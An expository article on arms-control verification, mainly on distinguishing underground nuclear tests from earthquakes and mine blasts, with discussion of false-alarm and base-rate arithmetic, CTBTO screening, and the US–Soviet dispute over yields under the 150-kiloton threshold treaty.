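# Telling Treaty Violations from Innocent Look-Alikes: Nuclear Tests, Chemical Weapons, Nuclear Material and AI Training Runs

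## Violations, look-alikes and the cost of false alarms

Arms control verification checks whether states keep their promises about weapons. Monitors seldom see a violation take place. They see a tremor on a seismogram, a trace of a chemical on a swab, or a gap between a plant's records and its stock, and each of these usually has an innocent cause. A monitor can therefore raise a false alarm, such as accusing a state of a nuclear test after an earthquake, or miss a real violation, such as a test recorded as an earthquake.

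The problem is oldest and best documented for nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It will enter into force only when all 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network that monitors rock, water and air for explosions and samples the air for radioactive material. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 planned stations were certified at the end of 2025.

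The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit plants that handle toxic chemicals and their precursors, many of which are also used to make ordinary products.

Nuclear safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to look for uranium and plutonium being diverted from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and the two never match exactly.

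No treaty yet limits the training of AI models. Researchers have proposed agreements that would ban or cap training runs (the computations that set a model's weights) above a certain size. A monitor would then have to tell a forbidden run from the lawful computing that the same chips can do.

### Detecting, identifying and judging

Catching a violation involves three separate tasks. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), then the technical advisory office of the US Congress, distinguished the first two in the *Executive Summary* of its 1988 report on test-ban monitoring. Detection means recognising that a seismic event has happened and locating it, while identification means working out whether a nuclear explosion caused it. The third task is judging that a state broke a rule and saying so.

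Under the test ban, computers at the International Data Centre in Vienna do most of the detecting. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, they match signals from different stations and send member states automatic event lists one, four and six hours after an event. Human analysts then correct the results and issue a reviewed bulletin within two days. CTBTO's executive secretary said in February that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO (2026)). That is roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

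The treaty text (CTBTO, 2023) gives the data centre standard criteria for screening out events that look natural, or man-made but not nuclear. The events that remain are those the centre could not screen out, and they may not be nuclear tests. Seismic and acoustic signals cannot reliably show whether an explosion was nuclear. Radioactive particles or gas can, but they may take days or weeks to drift to a station. The treaty leaves the final judgement on the nature of any event to the member states.

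Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspected a violation could ask for an on-site inspection. The 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and approval would take at least 30 votes. After the inspection, the council would consider whether anyone had broken the treaty and whether the requesting state had abused its right to ask. The drafters plainly saw false accusations as a harm in their own right, and they let the council penalize a state for a frivolous request. The council could bill that state for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, or suspend its right to sit on the council.

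None of this machinery is available yet. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) points out that short-notice inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. When the United States accused China in 2026 of conducting a very small test in 2020, no international body could send a team to investigate. For now, national governments judge suspected tests by combining the shared data with their own intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* likewise distinguishes "monitoring", the technical capability, from "verification", which is whether that capability is adequate for keeping a country secure.

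### Where to set the alarm

A false alarm is an innocent event that the monitoring method flags as a violation, and a miss is a violation that it does not flag. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent events that the method flags. This rate alone is not enough to work out how many of the alarms are false.

Most false alarms take few resources to resolve. In 2023 Belgium's national data centre reviewed 463 measurements of airborne particles to check detections flagged in Vienna, according to NDC.be's *Summary of activities in 2023*. The centre dismissed most of the detections as irrelevant to the treaty and found no clear sign of a nuclear explosion in the others. The review took some analysts' time, but an inspection takes far more resources, and a public accusation can damage the treaty itself. It can therefore be sensible to review a detection on weak evidence but require strong proof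 for an accusation. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) compares the standard for an accusation to the enforcement of a speed limit. Police whose radar shows 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone write no ticket, because speedometers and radar both err, but above 65 they have no doubts.

For any one method, moving the bar trades one mistake for the other. Ericsson, of Sweden's Research Institute of National Defence, gave this trade-off a precise form for test-ban monitoring. Ericsson (1972), in *The Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Discriminants*, starts from a discriminant, a measurable feature that differs between explosions and earthquakes. Here it compares the strength of two kinds of seismic wave. Earthquakes tend to give high values and explosions low ones, but the two ranges may overlap. The analyst picks a decision level, C,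 and treats every event at or below C as an explosion. That choice fixes two probabilities:

- FE, the chance of correctly identifying an explosion, once one has occurred;
- FQ, the chance of a false alarm about an earthquake, once one has occurred.

Raising C increases both FE and FQ. Plotting FE against FQ for every possible C gives what Ericsson calls an identification curve, which radio and radar engineers know as the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. A useless discriminant gives a diagonal line because it flags earthquakes as readily as explosions. A good one gives a curve that climbs steeply towards the top left corner, where the monitor flags nearly every explosion and almost no earthquakes.

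The curve made possible a division of labour that Ericsson (1970) had proposed two years earlier in *Event identification for test ban control*. Ericsson took the purpose of monitoring to be deterrence and held that politicians should set the probability that a would-be violator is exposed. They must also decide how many inspections to allow and how good these have to be or, if the treaty has no inspections, what rate of false alarms they can accept. These requirements can be drawn on the same diagram as the curve. In the simplest case they amount to a single point, and the curve must pass above it and to its left. Politicians choose the point, while seismologists work out the curve. Two governments can then agree on the science but disagree about the treaty, and they will know what they disagree about. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a later article in *Science* from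 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, likewise left the acceptable level of risk to each nation's political and military judgement.

As an illustration, Ericsson set a modest target for identifying explosions, at least 10 percent, and a strict limit on false alarms, no more than one per thousand earthquakes. At that false alarm rate, Ericsson calculated that a Canadian network could identify 12 percent of explosions in Nevada and a single Swedish station, Hagfors, could identify 78 percent. The two sets of events did not overlap, so the comparison is rough, but Hagfors's own figure fell to about 24 percent when Soviet explosions in Kazakhstan had to be distinguished from earthquakes in Central Asia. A false alarm rate therefore applies to a particular network watching a particular region, and has to be measured again for any other place.

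These percentages are also deliberately pessimistic. Each is a lower limit that Ericsson could state with 99 percent confidence, and small samples lower such limits sharply. For one Norwegian station, Ericsson had only four Nevada explosions and nine North American earthquakes, and the limit was 14 percent. Yet the two groups did not overlap, and simple bell curves fitted to the same thirteen events would put the figure near 98 percent. The gap reflects how little was known about the discriminant more than any weakness in it. It is just as easy to overrate a discriminant. Shumway and Blandford, in *Simulation of Discrimination Analysis*, warn that analysts often judge a discriminant by its error rate on the data they used to construct it, and nothing guarantees the same rate on new events.

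### Rare violations among many earthquakes

Even an accurately measured false alarm rate does not tell a monitor what to make of an alarm. That depends on the base rate, which is how common violations are among all the events under examination. If V violations and N innocent events occur in a year, and the method flags a share d of the violations and a share f of the innocent events, then

share of alarms that are real = (V × d) / (V × d + N × f).

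OTA's chapter *Identifying Seismic Events* supplies realistic values of N for the Soviet Union. It starts with a formula fitted to ten years of earthquakes worldwide, in which the yearly number grows about eightfold for each one-unit drop in magnitude. It then assigns 7 percent of the total to the Soviet Union and removes the two-thirds that happen under the sea, where acoustic sensors easily pick out a nuclear explosion. That leaves about 183 earthquakes a year on Soviet land at body-wave magnitude (mb) 4.0 and above. Body-wave magnitude measures an earthquake's size from short-period waves that pass through the Earth.

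Suppose a method flags 1 percent of earthquakes, the Soviet Union carries out one secret test a year, and the method has a 90 percent chance of catching that test. These three figures are illustrative, but the earthquake counts come from OTA.

| Magnitude (mb) | Earthquakes a year on Soviet land | False alarms a year | Real tests caught a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
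| 4.0 and above | 183 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 33% |
| 3.5 and above | 500 | 5 | 0.9 | 15% |
| 3.0 and above | 1,400 | 14 | 0.9 | 6% |
| 2.5 and above | 4,000 | 40 | 0.9 | 2% |

The method is equally accurate in every row. Only the number of earthquakes changes, and as it grows, alarms go from deserving serious attention to being wrong 98 times in 100. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,600 at magnitude 3.0 and above, and to about one in 4,400 at 2.5.

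The base rate can also fall because states comply with a treaty, which makes each alarm less likely to be real. *Definition and identification of seismic events in the USSR in 1971* lists 180 earthquakes and 19 explosions for that year, when underground testing was still legal. With the same 1 percent false-alarm rate and 90 percent detection rate, about nine in ten alarms would be real. If states mostly obeyed a ban, that share would fall to a third with the same instruments.

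The table understates the difficulty of monitoring small events. Their signals are weaker, so a real method would get worse from row to row. The table also leaves out industrial blasting, and OTA estimated that a monitor working down to magnitude 2.0 would detect perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 chemical explosions a year. However, more than 90 percent of Soviet seismic events are too deep or in too implausible a place to be nuclear tests, and the table doesn't reflect that an analyst can discard these before applying any finer discriminant. For larger events, 1 percent is therefore not a demanding standard for the whole procedure.

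Monitoring also leaves some events that nobody can identify as either violations or innocent look-alikes. OTA estimated that stations outside the Soviet Union could identify 90 percent of events at magnitude 4.0, which would leave about 18 of some 180 earthquakes a year without a confident explanation. OTA argued that a cheater would not see these as 18 chances to cheat, as a critic of the treaty might, because any given test would have only a one-in-ten chance of going unidentified. This is mostly right, but it assumes that explosions escape identification as often as earthquakes do. In the same chapter, OTA concedes that its most robust discriminant works better on small earthquakes than on small explosions.

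### How much detection is enough to deter

OTA compared a test ban to an agreement that keeps two parties on opposite banks of a frozen river. The thinness of the ice stands for the chance of getting caught, and the depth of the water for the consequences. Whether thin ice stops someone from crossing depends on how deep the water is and what lies on the far side.

Simple arithmetic gives the same result. Suppose a secret test brings a state a gain G if it goes unnoticed and a loss L if it is exposed, and let p be the chance of exposure. Cheating is worthwhile on average only if (1 − p) × G is larger than p × L. At p = 14 percent, the figure Ericsson obtained from the Norwegian station, a state that reasons this way will hold back if L is more than about 6.1 times G. Ericsson thought a probability this low "could be judged to give a sufficient deterrence". A weapons programme may also need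 several tests. If each carries an independent 14 percent risk of exposure, the risk that at least one of five tests is exposed is 53 percent. The assumption of independence is weak, since a trick that hides the first test may also hide the other four.

A monitor who accepts a low p can set a strict alarm threshold and avoid many false alarms. But an alarm deters only if it has consequences, and here the base rate matters again. Suppose a treaty allows five inspections a year, the monitor picks at random among the flagged events, and inspectors never overlook a real test. With the rates in the table, a violator at magnitude 4.0 faces nearly the full 90 percent risk of exposure, because five inspections cover almost every alarm. The risk falls to about 30 percent at 3.0 and about 11 percent at 2.5. The risk at 2.5 is still above Ericsson's illustrative 10 percent, but about three dozen alarms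 a year go uninspected at that magnitude.

Without inspections, the verdict depends on how governments interpret the evidence, and their views of the other side's motives affect that interpretation. OTA extended the river story to illustrate this. Suppose two observers find the same marks on the ice. One who thinks the ice was thin, the water deep and the far bank worthless will be slow to blame a trespasser, while one who thinks the crossing was safe and the prize large will more readily see footprints. In the formula, they agree on d and f but disagree about V.

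Evasion exploits the same weakness. A violator who expects monitoring has good reason to make a test look small, and OTA judged that muffling could reduce the signal of a 1 to 10 kiloton explosion to that of a magnitude 2 to 3 earthquake. There are thousands of earthquakes that size, as well as ordinary quarry blasts. OTA concluded that seismic networks could confidently identify explosions below 1 kiloton if nobody could hide a test. The practical limit is higher because the networks have to cope with any credible attempt at concealment, and deciding what is credible requires judging how far the other side would go. That judgment blurs the line Ericsson drew between politics and seismology. Ericsson's identification curve was also based on ordinary weapons tests, so it may not describe concealed ones.

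## Telling underground nuclear tests from earthquakes and mine blasts

Every method of telling explosions from earthquakes in test-ban monitoring relies on a difference in how they move the ground. An underground nuclear explosion presses outward on the surrounding rock about equally in all directions, which produces mainly compressional (P) waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, which produces mainly shear (S) waves, in which the ground moves at right angles to the path. According to OTA's *Identifying Seismic Events*, an earthquake's P waves are about 20 percent as strong as its S waves. An earthquake's P waves also vary with direction, so some stations first record a push away from the source and others a pull towards it, whereas all stations first record a push from an explosion.

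The part of a fault that slips is also much larger than the cavity around a bomb, and a larger source produces longer waves. Earthquakes therefore tend to put more of their energy into slow surface waves, which travel along the Earth's surface. Of the two types, Rayleigh waves roll the ground up and down, and Love waves shake it from side to side. In theory, a perfectly symmetrical explosion produces P waves and Rayleigh waves but no Love waves.

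### A theory that failed its test

Strong Love waves do not prove that a seismic event was an earthquake. Seismologists at first hoped they would, because they expected explosions to make almost none. But in the early 1960s they found that some explosions generate quite strong Love waves and horizontal shear waves, so a monitor who trusted the theory would have mistaken those tests for earthquakes. Taylor (1995) explains in *A Review of Broadband Regional Discrimination Studies of NTS Explosions*, a survey of work on the Nevada Test Site, that an explosion can release stress already stored in the Earth's crust, which produces some earthquake-like motion.

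Seismologists came to give little weight to a discriminant based on theory alone until it had passed stringent tests on known explosions and earthquakes. Measurements sometimes contradicted theory. In theory, explosions should produce relatively more high-frequency energy than earthquakes because their source is smaller and more sudden. Yet in the western United States, small earthquakes had more energy at 6 to 8 hertz (cycles per second) than Nevada nuclear tests of similar magnitude. Analysts could still use this difference, but only because they knew its direction from measurements.

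### Location and depth

Location rules out more events as nuclear tests than any other discriminant. If an event lies under the ocean and underwater microphones detected nothing, it was an earthquake. On land, analysts can rule out places where a test is implausible, such as beneath a city or in an area with no sign of human activity. But location is an estimate, and an error can create a false alarm. In April 1991 Pakistan at first placed an event near India's nuclear test site. Taylor reports that seismologists needed data from additional open stations to establish where it had happened.

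Depth is the next most useful discriminant. By 1988 nobody had set off a nuclear explosion deeper than about 2.5 km, and hardly any boreholes went below 10 km, while many earthquakes start far deeper. Seismologists estimate depth from the arrival times of P waves at four or more stations. They can improve the estimate by using waves that travel up from the source, reflect off the surface and arrive a little after the direct wave. The delay between the two arrivals shows how deep the source was. To allow for an unusually deep test, the Office of Technology Assessment wanted high confidence that an event was below 15 km before anyone called it an earthquake on depth alone.

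Screening events by depth works in principle as well for small events as for large ones, but it needs clear signals, and it cannot show that a shallow earthquake wasn't an explosion. Analysts in Vienna set the depth to zero for the many events where the data cannot exclude a source near the surface.

### Surface waves against body waves

For shallow events on land, the most robust way to tell an explosion from an earthquake is to compare two magnitudes. Body-wave magnitude (mb) measures P waves at about 1 hertz, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) measures surface waves at about 0.05 hertz, or one cycle every 20 seconds. At the same mb, an earthquake usually has a larger Ms than an explosion.

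Ericsson's 1972 paper gives a clear example of how an explosion can differ from an earthquake. In February 1968 the Lillehammer station in Norway measured a surface-wave magnitude (Ms) of 4.0 for both an earthquake in the western United States and a nuclear explosion in Nevada. The body-wave magnitude (mb) was 4.6 for the earthquake and 5.4 for the explosion. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so the explosion's P waves were about six times as strong for the same surface waves. This comparison could not separate another pair in the paper. In July 1968 an earthquake in southwestern Asia had an mb of 5.9 and an Ms of 3.9, while a Soviet explosion had an mb of 6.0 and the same Ms.

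Small events are the hardest to identify because background noise hides their surface waves. In the Nevada data, analysts often could not measure surface waves from explosions below an mb of 3.5 to 4.0, though they could measure them from earthquakes down to about 2.5. Missing surface waves therefore suggest an explosion, but the stations might also have been too noisy or too far away to detect them.

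Poorly placed stations can cause a false alarm even when the signals are clear, because an earthquake sends strong surface waves in some directions and weak ones in others. In *Isolating Source Information in mb and Ms With Model-Based Corrections*, Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2010) give the example of an earthquake that five stations record, four of them in weak directions. Its average surface-wave magnitude (Ms) could be low enough to make it look like an explosion. They propose using the highest Ms at any station instead of the average, since a single strong reading is evidence of an earthquake.

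Anderson and colleagues also build their test around the usual presumption in monitoring that every event is an explosion until the seismic evidence shows otherwise. This is a sensible way to avoid missing explosions, but it makes a failed test easy to misread. Failing the test means only that the event has not been shown to be an earthquake, which is far from proof that it was an explosion.

Seismologists also don't fully understand why the comparison works. *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (2015) points out that three announced North Korean nuclear tests had higher Ms values than other explosions with a similar mb. One of them, with an mb of 4.5 and an Ms of 3.6, fell between the values for Eurasian earthquakes and those for Eurasian explosions.

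### P waves against S waves, and high frequencies against low

Stations within about 2,000 km of an event can record higher frequencies, and analysts can compare the P and S waves recorded there. A high P/S ratio points to an explosion, but the rock between source and station also changes the ratio. If that rock blocks or absorbs the S waves, an earthquake looks like an explosion.

Walter, Mayeda and colleagues (2005), in *Regional Seismic Discrimination Optimization With and Without Nuclear Test Data*, use ordinary earthquakes to learn how seismic amplitudes at each station change with distance and magnitude, then subtract the expected amplitudes from those of a new event. This is practical because earthquakes happen in many places where nobody has recorded a nuclear test at close range. They found another large improvement when they added several amplitude ratios together, each with its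 own weight. But choosing the weights requires data from explosions as well as earthquakes, and the best weights vary by region for reasons they could not fully explain.

The ratio is much less reliable at a single nearby station. *Evaluating Physics Informed Neural Network Performance for Seismic Discrimination* (Kong, Walter and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from within 250 km in four parts of the United States. A dividing line at a ratio of 1 misclassified about 10 percent of earthquake recordings and 35 percent of explosion recordings. Direction is again part of the reason, because an earthquake can send strong P waves and weak S waves towards one station. Scattering in shallow rock also contributes, according to simulations in *Broad-band Modeling of Earthquakes in the Rock Valley, Nevada* (Pitarka, Walter and Pyle, 2025).

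Averaging over many stations removes much of the error. Near Mount St Helens in Washington state, the median ratio from at least 16 stations identified at least 98 percent of explosions with at most 6.3 percent false alarms, according to *Seismic discrimination of controlled explosions and earthquakes*. Results were worse with four stations or fewer, which is a serious limit for test-ban monitoring because a state planning a secret test is unlikely to allow 16 foreign seismometers around the site.

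Another option is to compare low and high frequencies within one type of wave, which works on events too small to produce measurable surface waves. In Nevada, the ratio of energy at 1 to 2 hertz to energy at 6 to 8 hertz separated the two groups about as well as any other discriminant that Taylor reviewed on similar recordings. Much of the contrast may have come from the ground there, so a different test site could give a different result. An explosion can throw up the layers of earth above it, which add low-frequency energy when they fall back, and weak, porous rock reduces the high frequencies.

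### Error rates since 1971

At a seminar in Oslo in November 1971, the Swedish seismologists Israelson and Ericsson presented figures that seem to conflict. Israelson (1972), in *Seismic Identification Using Short Period Hagfors Data*, studied 32 presumed explosions in the Soviet Union and China and 177 earthquakes across Eurasia, recorded at the Hagfors station in Sweden. Israelson described each P-wave signal with twenty numbers, ten for how its strength changed over the first ten seconds and ten for its frequencies. The method identified about 90 percent of the explosions and mistook a few percent of the earthquakes for explosions. Ericsson's identification rate for North American explosions recorded at Lillehammer was 14 percent.

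Israelson's number is the share of explosions that the method caught, while Ericsson's is the minimum share that could be guaranteed from thirteen events with false alarms held to one in a thousand. OTA counted 183 earthquakes a year on Soviet land at magnitude 4.0 and above. With that many earthquakes, a false alarm rate of 3 percent would mean five or six false alarms a year, and a rate of one in a thousand would mean one every five or six years.

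Most of Israelson's false alarms were deep earthquakes, which a good depth estimate would have ruled out as explosions. Israelson also tried classifying an event only when the classification had at least 95 percent probability, which left about 10 percent of the earthquakes and about 10 percent of the explosions undecided.

The choice of stations mattered even more in Ericsson's comparisons of Ms and mb. For explosions in eastern Kazakhstan and earthquakes near the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, the guaranteed share was close to 100 percent with a network spread over six countries. It was 0.03 percent with a single large array in Montana, though that array had recorded few explosions.

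By the 1980s American researchers had enough known events for a more thorough test. The main study in Taylor's review covered 233 Nevada explosions and 130 earthquakes in the western United States, recorded at four stations. Single discriminants misclassified up to 25 percent of events even when averaged over the four stations, and many events lacked the necessary measurements. A combination of discriminants misclassified 0 to 2 percent of explosions and 3 to 4 percent of earthquakes. Errors were more common below magnitude 4, where a secret test is most likely. Taylor also warned that the explosions all came from one area, so they probably looked more alike than tests spread over the whole region would.

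More recent work describes the source with a moment tensor, a set of six numbers that represents the forces acting there. An earthquake's slip on a fault and an explosion's push in all directions give different patterns. *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere* (2024) scales the six numbers to remove the effect of the event's size, then tests whether the pattern fits better among known earthquakes or known explosions. In the western United States, the method correctly classified 99 percent of explosions and 98 percent of earthquakes. It missed only two of the 140 explosions, a 1983 nuclear test called Crowdie and a 2018 chemical explosion in a deep borehole. It also identified all the North Korean tests from 2006 to 2017.

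| Study | Events | Explosions identified | Earthquakes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israelson | Eurasia, one station | about 90% | a few percent |
| Taylor | Western US, four stations, combined discriminants | 98–100% | 3–4% |
| *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere* | Western US, moment tensors | 99% | 2% |
| *Seismic discrimination of controlled explosions and earthquakes* | Mount St Helens, P/S, 16 or more stations | at least 98% | at most 6.3% |
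| Kong and colleagues | Four US regions, P/S, single stations | 65% of recordings | 10% of recordings |

The studies cover such different events that the table cannot measure progress over time. Still, none of the false alarm rates comes near one in a thousand. This is partly a choice. Taylor notes that researchers commonly set the dividing line as if explosions and earthquakes were equally common and both mistakes equally costly. In general, an analyst who wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes low should flag an event when

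P(explosion) × C(miss) × f(explosion) > P(earthquake) × C(false alarm) × f(earthquake).

Here P is how likely each type of event is before anyone looks at the signal, C is how bad each mistake is, and f is how well the measurements fit each type. Dropping P and C from both sides gives the researchers' usual line. With one secret test among 1,400 earthquakes, that line makes sense only if a miss is about 1,400 times as bad as a false alarm. Taylor leaves the seriousness of each mistake to political judgment, much as Ericsson did.

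Machine learning has raised accuracy, but mostly in or near the regions that supplied the training data. Kong and colleagues trained neural networks on three regions and tested them on the fourth. The version that also received the P/S ratio as an input did best in every region. They also tried training a network to follow the rule that a high ratio means an explosion. This did not consistently help, because the rule was wrong for about 24 percent of the recordings.

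In *Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination*, Rathnayaka, Maguire and colleagues (2025) found that a network trained on local events reached at least 90 percent accuracy in a Swedish mining region, while one trained on events from the United States did worse there. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the errors are missed nuclear explosions. For example, *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) reports 93.5 percent accuracy over seven types of event, most of which are not nuclear explosions.

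### A missed explosion and a false alarm

Taylor examined two events that the discriminants had misclassified. One was Queso, a Nevada nuclear test with the frequency content of an earthquake. Taylor compared it with Pera, a nearby test of similar size and depth. The two explosions differed in nearly the same way on instruments about 90 metres away as they did at a station 400 km away. The odd signal must therefore have arisen at the source, and Taylor traced it to unusual ground conditions close to the explosion. Taylor's main concern with any such error was whether the testing country could control its cause, because a country that could might use it to evade detection.

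A magnitude 3.5 event in central Utah on 14 May 1981 caused a false alarm. It had almost no Love waves, little high-frequency energy and a high mb for its Ms. Several discriminants failed together, so combining them did not help. They had not failed this way on an ordinary earthquake 93 km away a year earlier.

Taylor noticed that the seismogram looked more like one from a cavity collapse at the Nevada Test Site than like an earthquake or an explosion. The event was in a coal-mining area, and although the mine's engineers kept no records of collapses, they vividly remembered a major one on that date, in a room that may have been 150 metres on each side. Taylor then modelled a mine roof breaking away, falling for about a second and hitting the floor, and the calculated signal matched the recording quite well. Taylor thought the event would probably have remained unexplained without the information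 from the mine and a database of known events. It was too small to alarm anyone in Utah, but a similar signal from a closed country could have been much harder to explain.

### Mine blasts and rockbursts

Mines produce several kinds of seismic event. In a rockburst, rock under great pressure suddenly bursts into a tunnel. OTA treated rockbursts as small, very shallow earthquakes, generally below magnitude 4.0. Later work distinguishes events in which rock slips along a surface from "crush-type" events, in which rock closes in on an opening. The bursts and tunnel fractures modelled in *Description of seismic sources in underground mines* (2022) were all crush-type, so comparing them only with ordinary earthquakes could be misleading.

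Mine blasts are harder than earthquakes to tell from nuclear tests because a chemical explosion is physically so similar to a small nuclear one. OTA expected thousands of chemical explosions each year in the Soviet Union, most of them small. But in the United States, about 20 mines each set off blasts of around 0.2 kilotons tens of times a year. Blasts seldom exceed magnitude 4.0, though a few reach 4.5.

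In large industrial blasts, miners usually fire more than a hundred small charges a few metres apart, with short delays between them, to break and move rock. This ripple firing helps distinguish these blasts from nuclear tests because it spreads the source over time and space, which makes the signal look more like a small earthquake. Research in the 1980s suggested that it also leaves a recognisable pattern at 30 to 50 hertz, which only nearby stations can record. Single blasts above about 0.5 kilotons are rare and usually shallow enough to deform the surface visibly. A crater without radioactive traces would point to a chemical explosion.

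Walter and colleagues compared mine blasts with nuclear tests recorded at the same station. Nuclear tests, single chemical shots and ripple-fired blasts all had similar P/S ratios at high frequencies, so this ratio cannot separate them. However, the energy of ripple-fired blasts fell off faster between 1 and 8 hertz. Monitors can use this difference, but it makes calibration harder, because mine blasts are often the only known explosions in a region and a method tuned on ripple-fired blasts would be worse at recognising nuclear tests. The difference may also explain why the American neural network did poorly in Sweden. It was trained on single shots in boreholes, while the Swedish mine used ripple firing 800 to 900 metres underground.

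Mines also tend to blast on a routine schedule. *Seismic discrimination between earthquakes and explosions in the Middle East* describes how researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory identified mine blasts for a station in Morocco. They looked for groups of similar signals that came repeatedly from one place during working hours, then used these as known explosions to test discriminants. But a regular schedule is only circumstantial evidence, and a state could use a mine as cover. Simulations cited by Taylor suggest that a large ripple-fired blast might hide a simultaneous nuclear explosion about a twentieth of its size.

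For these reasons, OTA suggested asking states to announce certain blasts in advance, accept inspections, or allow monitoring at the time of firing. The test-ban treaty adopted a weaker measure, voluntary reporting of single chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more. The blasts that OTA found common at American mines, equivalent to 200 tonnes of TNT, would fall below that threshold. Canada has passed a law requiring explosions at or above that threshold to be reported, but Justice Canada lists the provision as not in force.

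### Screening in Vienna

The International Data Centre uses some of these discriminants to screen out events that look natural or non-nuclear. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* (2000) describes the original screening design, whose criteria included depth, Ms against mb, offshore location and regional P/S ratios. The design accounted for measurement errors, so that the centre would screen out an event only at a set level of confidence.

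*Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, a 2025 conference poster by Villagrán, Mialle and Graham of the CTBTO staff, describes the current screening rules. The computer does not consider events with an mb below 3.5. It scores the others on depth, Ms against mb, and underwater sound, and screens out any event with a positive score on at least one of these. The centre still calculates a P/S score but does not use it, because a working group of member states judged that it could screen out a real explosion. The states thus accepted more unexplained events to lower the risk of missing an explosion.

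Based on the results since 2012, Villagrán and colleagues expect the following shares in a typical year:

| Outcome | Share of reviewed events |
|---|---|
| Screened out as natural or non-nuclear | 32% |
| Not considered, mb below 3.5 | 35% |
| Too little data for any score | 19% |
| Scored but not screened out | 14% |

In 2024 the centre reviewed 34,849 events. About 5,000 of them, or some 14 a day, were scored but could not be screened out. Nearly all of these were presumably earthquakes or industrial explosions. Screening works far better on large events, removing about 95 percent of those above magnitude 6 but only about 45 percent of those between 3.5 and 4. It doesn't help at magnitudes 2 to 3, where a muffled test might fall. Few users seem to depend on the screened results. The poster lists 117 subscriptions to the full reviewed bulletin and 15 to the screened version.

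North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, went through this process while the network was still less than 60 percent complete. *North Korea*, a 2007 article by Pearce, the head of the centre's monitoring section, reports that more than ten of the main seismic stations detected the test. An automatic list gave its location within two hours. Analysts then narrowed the likely area from about 2,500 square kilometres to under 1,000, the treaty's limit for an on-site inspection. That day's bulletin listed more than 100 events, and the test was one of ten that the computers did not screen out. Member states were responsible for choosing among the ten, though in this case North Korea had announced the test.

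## The dispute over Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

Some agreements allow an activity up to a certain size, as proposed caps on AI training runs would, so a monitor who has identified the activity still has to measure it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations around the world easily detect a test that large, but establishing whether its yield was 140 kilotons or 180 is much harder. Both governments observed the limit from 1976, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, and for much of that period the US government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations.

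The negotiators had expected trouble with measurement. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American team, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the two sides agreed not to count one or two slight, accidental breaches a year as violations, because even weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly. The two sides also promised to exchange geological data and the yields of two past tests for each distinct part of their test sites, but only once the treaty was ratified. The Senate twice failed to complete ratification, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. As a result, the Soviet Union did not hand over the data that might have settled those doubts.

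### From magnitude to yield

Estimating a yield takes two steps. Seismologists first average the body-wave magnitudes (mb) from many stations. They then convert the result into a yield, using a formula based on explosions whose yields they know. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give one formula for each country's main test site, with the yield Y in kilotons:

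- Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The Nevada formula dates from 1981, but the Semipalatinsk formula dates from 1992, after the dispute was over. So in the 1980s American analysts had to start from tests outside the Soviet Union, mostly in Nevada, and adjust for the difference between the sites.

That difference comes mainly from rock far below the explosions. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot, and hot rock absorbs much of the energy of P waves passing through it. The mantle under Semipalatinsk is cooler, so stronger waves reach distant stations. American scientists had early evidence of this in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot in Alaska. The formula then in use, which was based on Nevada tests, overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

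Suppose the Soviet Union tests a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk. The logarithm of 150 is 2.18, so the magnitude should be 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 = 6.08. An analyst who puts 6.08 into the Nevada formula gets log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or about 467 kilotons. A legal test would appear to be about three times its actual size, and a Soviet test of only 44 kilotons would appear to be at the limit.

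### Half a correction

The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which monitors foreign nuclear tests for the US government, began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons as soon as the limit took effect in 1976. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow strongly rejected the claims. In 1977 the center's scientific panel unanimously agreed that analysts should subtract a correction from the seismic magnitudes of Soviet tests. But according to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating the yield of a Soviet test.

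Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, wrote that the official correction was 0.2 magnitude units but that the correct value for Semipalatinsk was about 0.45. One of their arguments used surface waves, which largely bypass the hot mantle and so give a separate estimate of yield. Another used the travel times of P waves, which move more slowly through hot rock.

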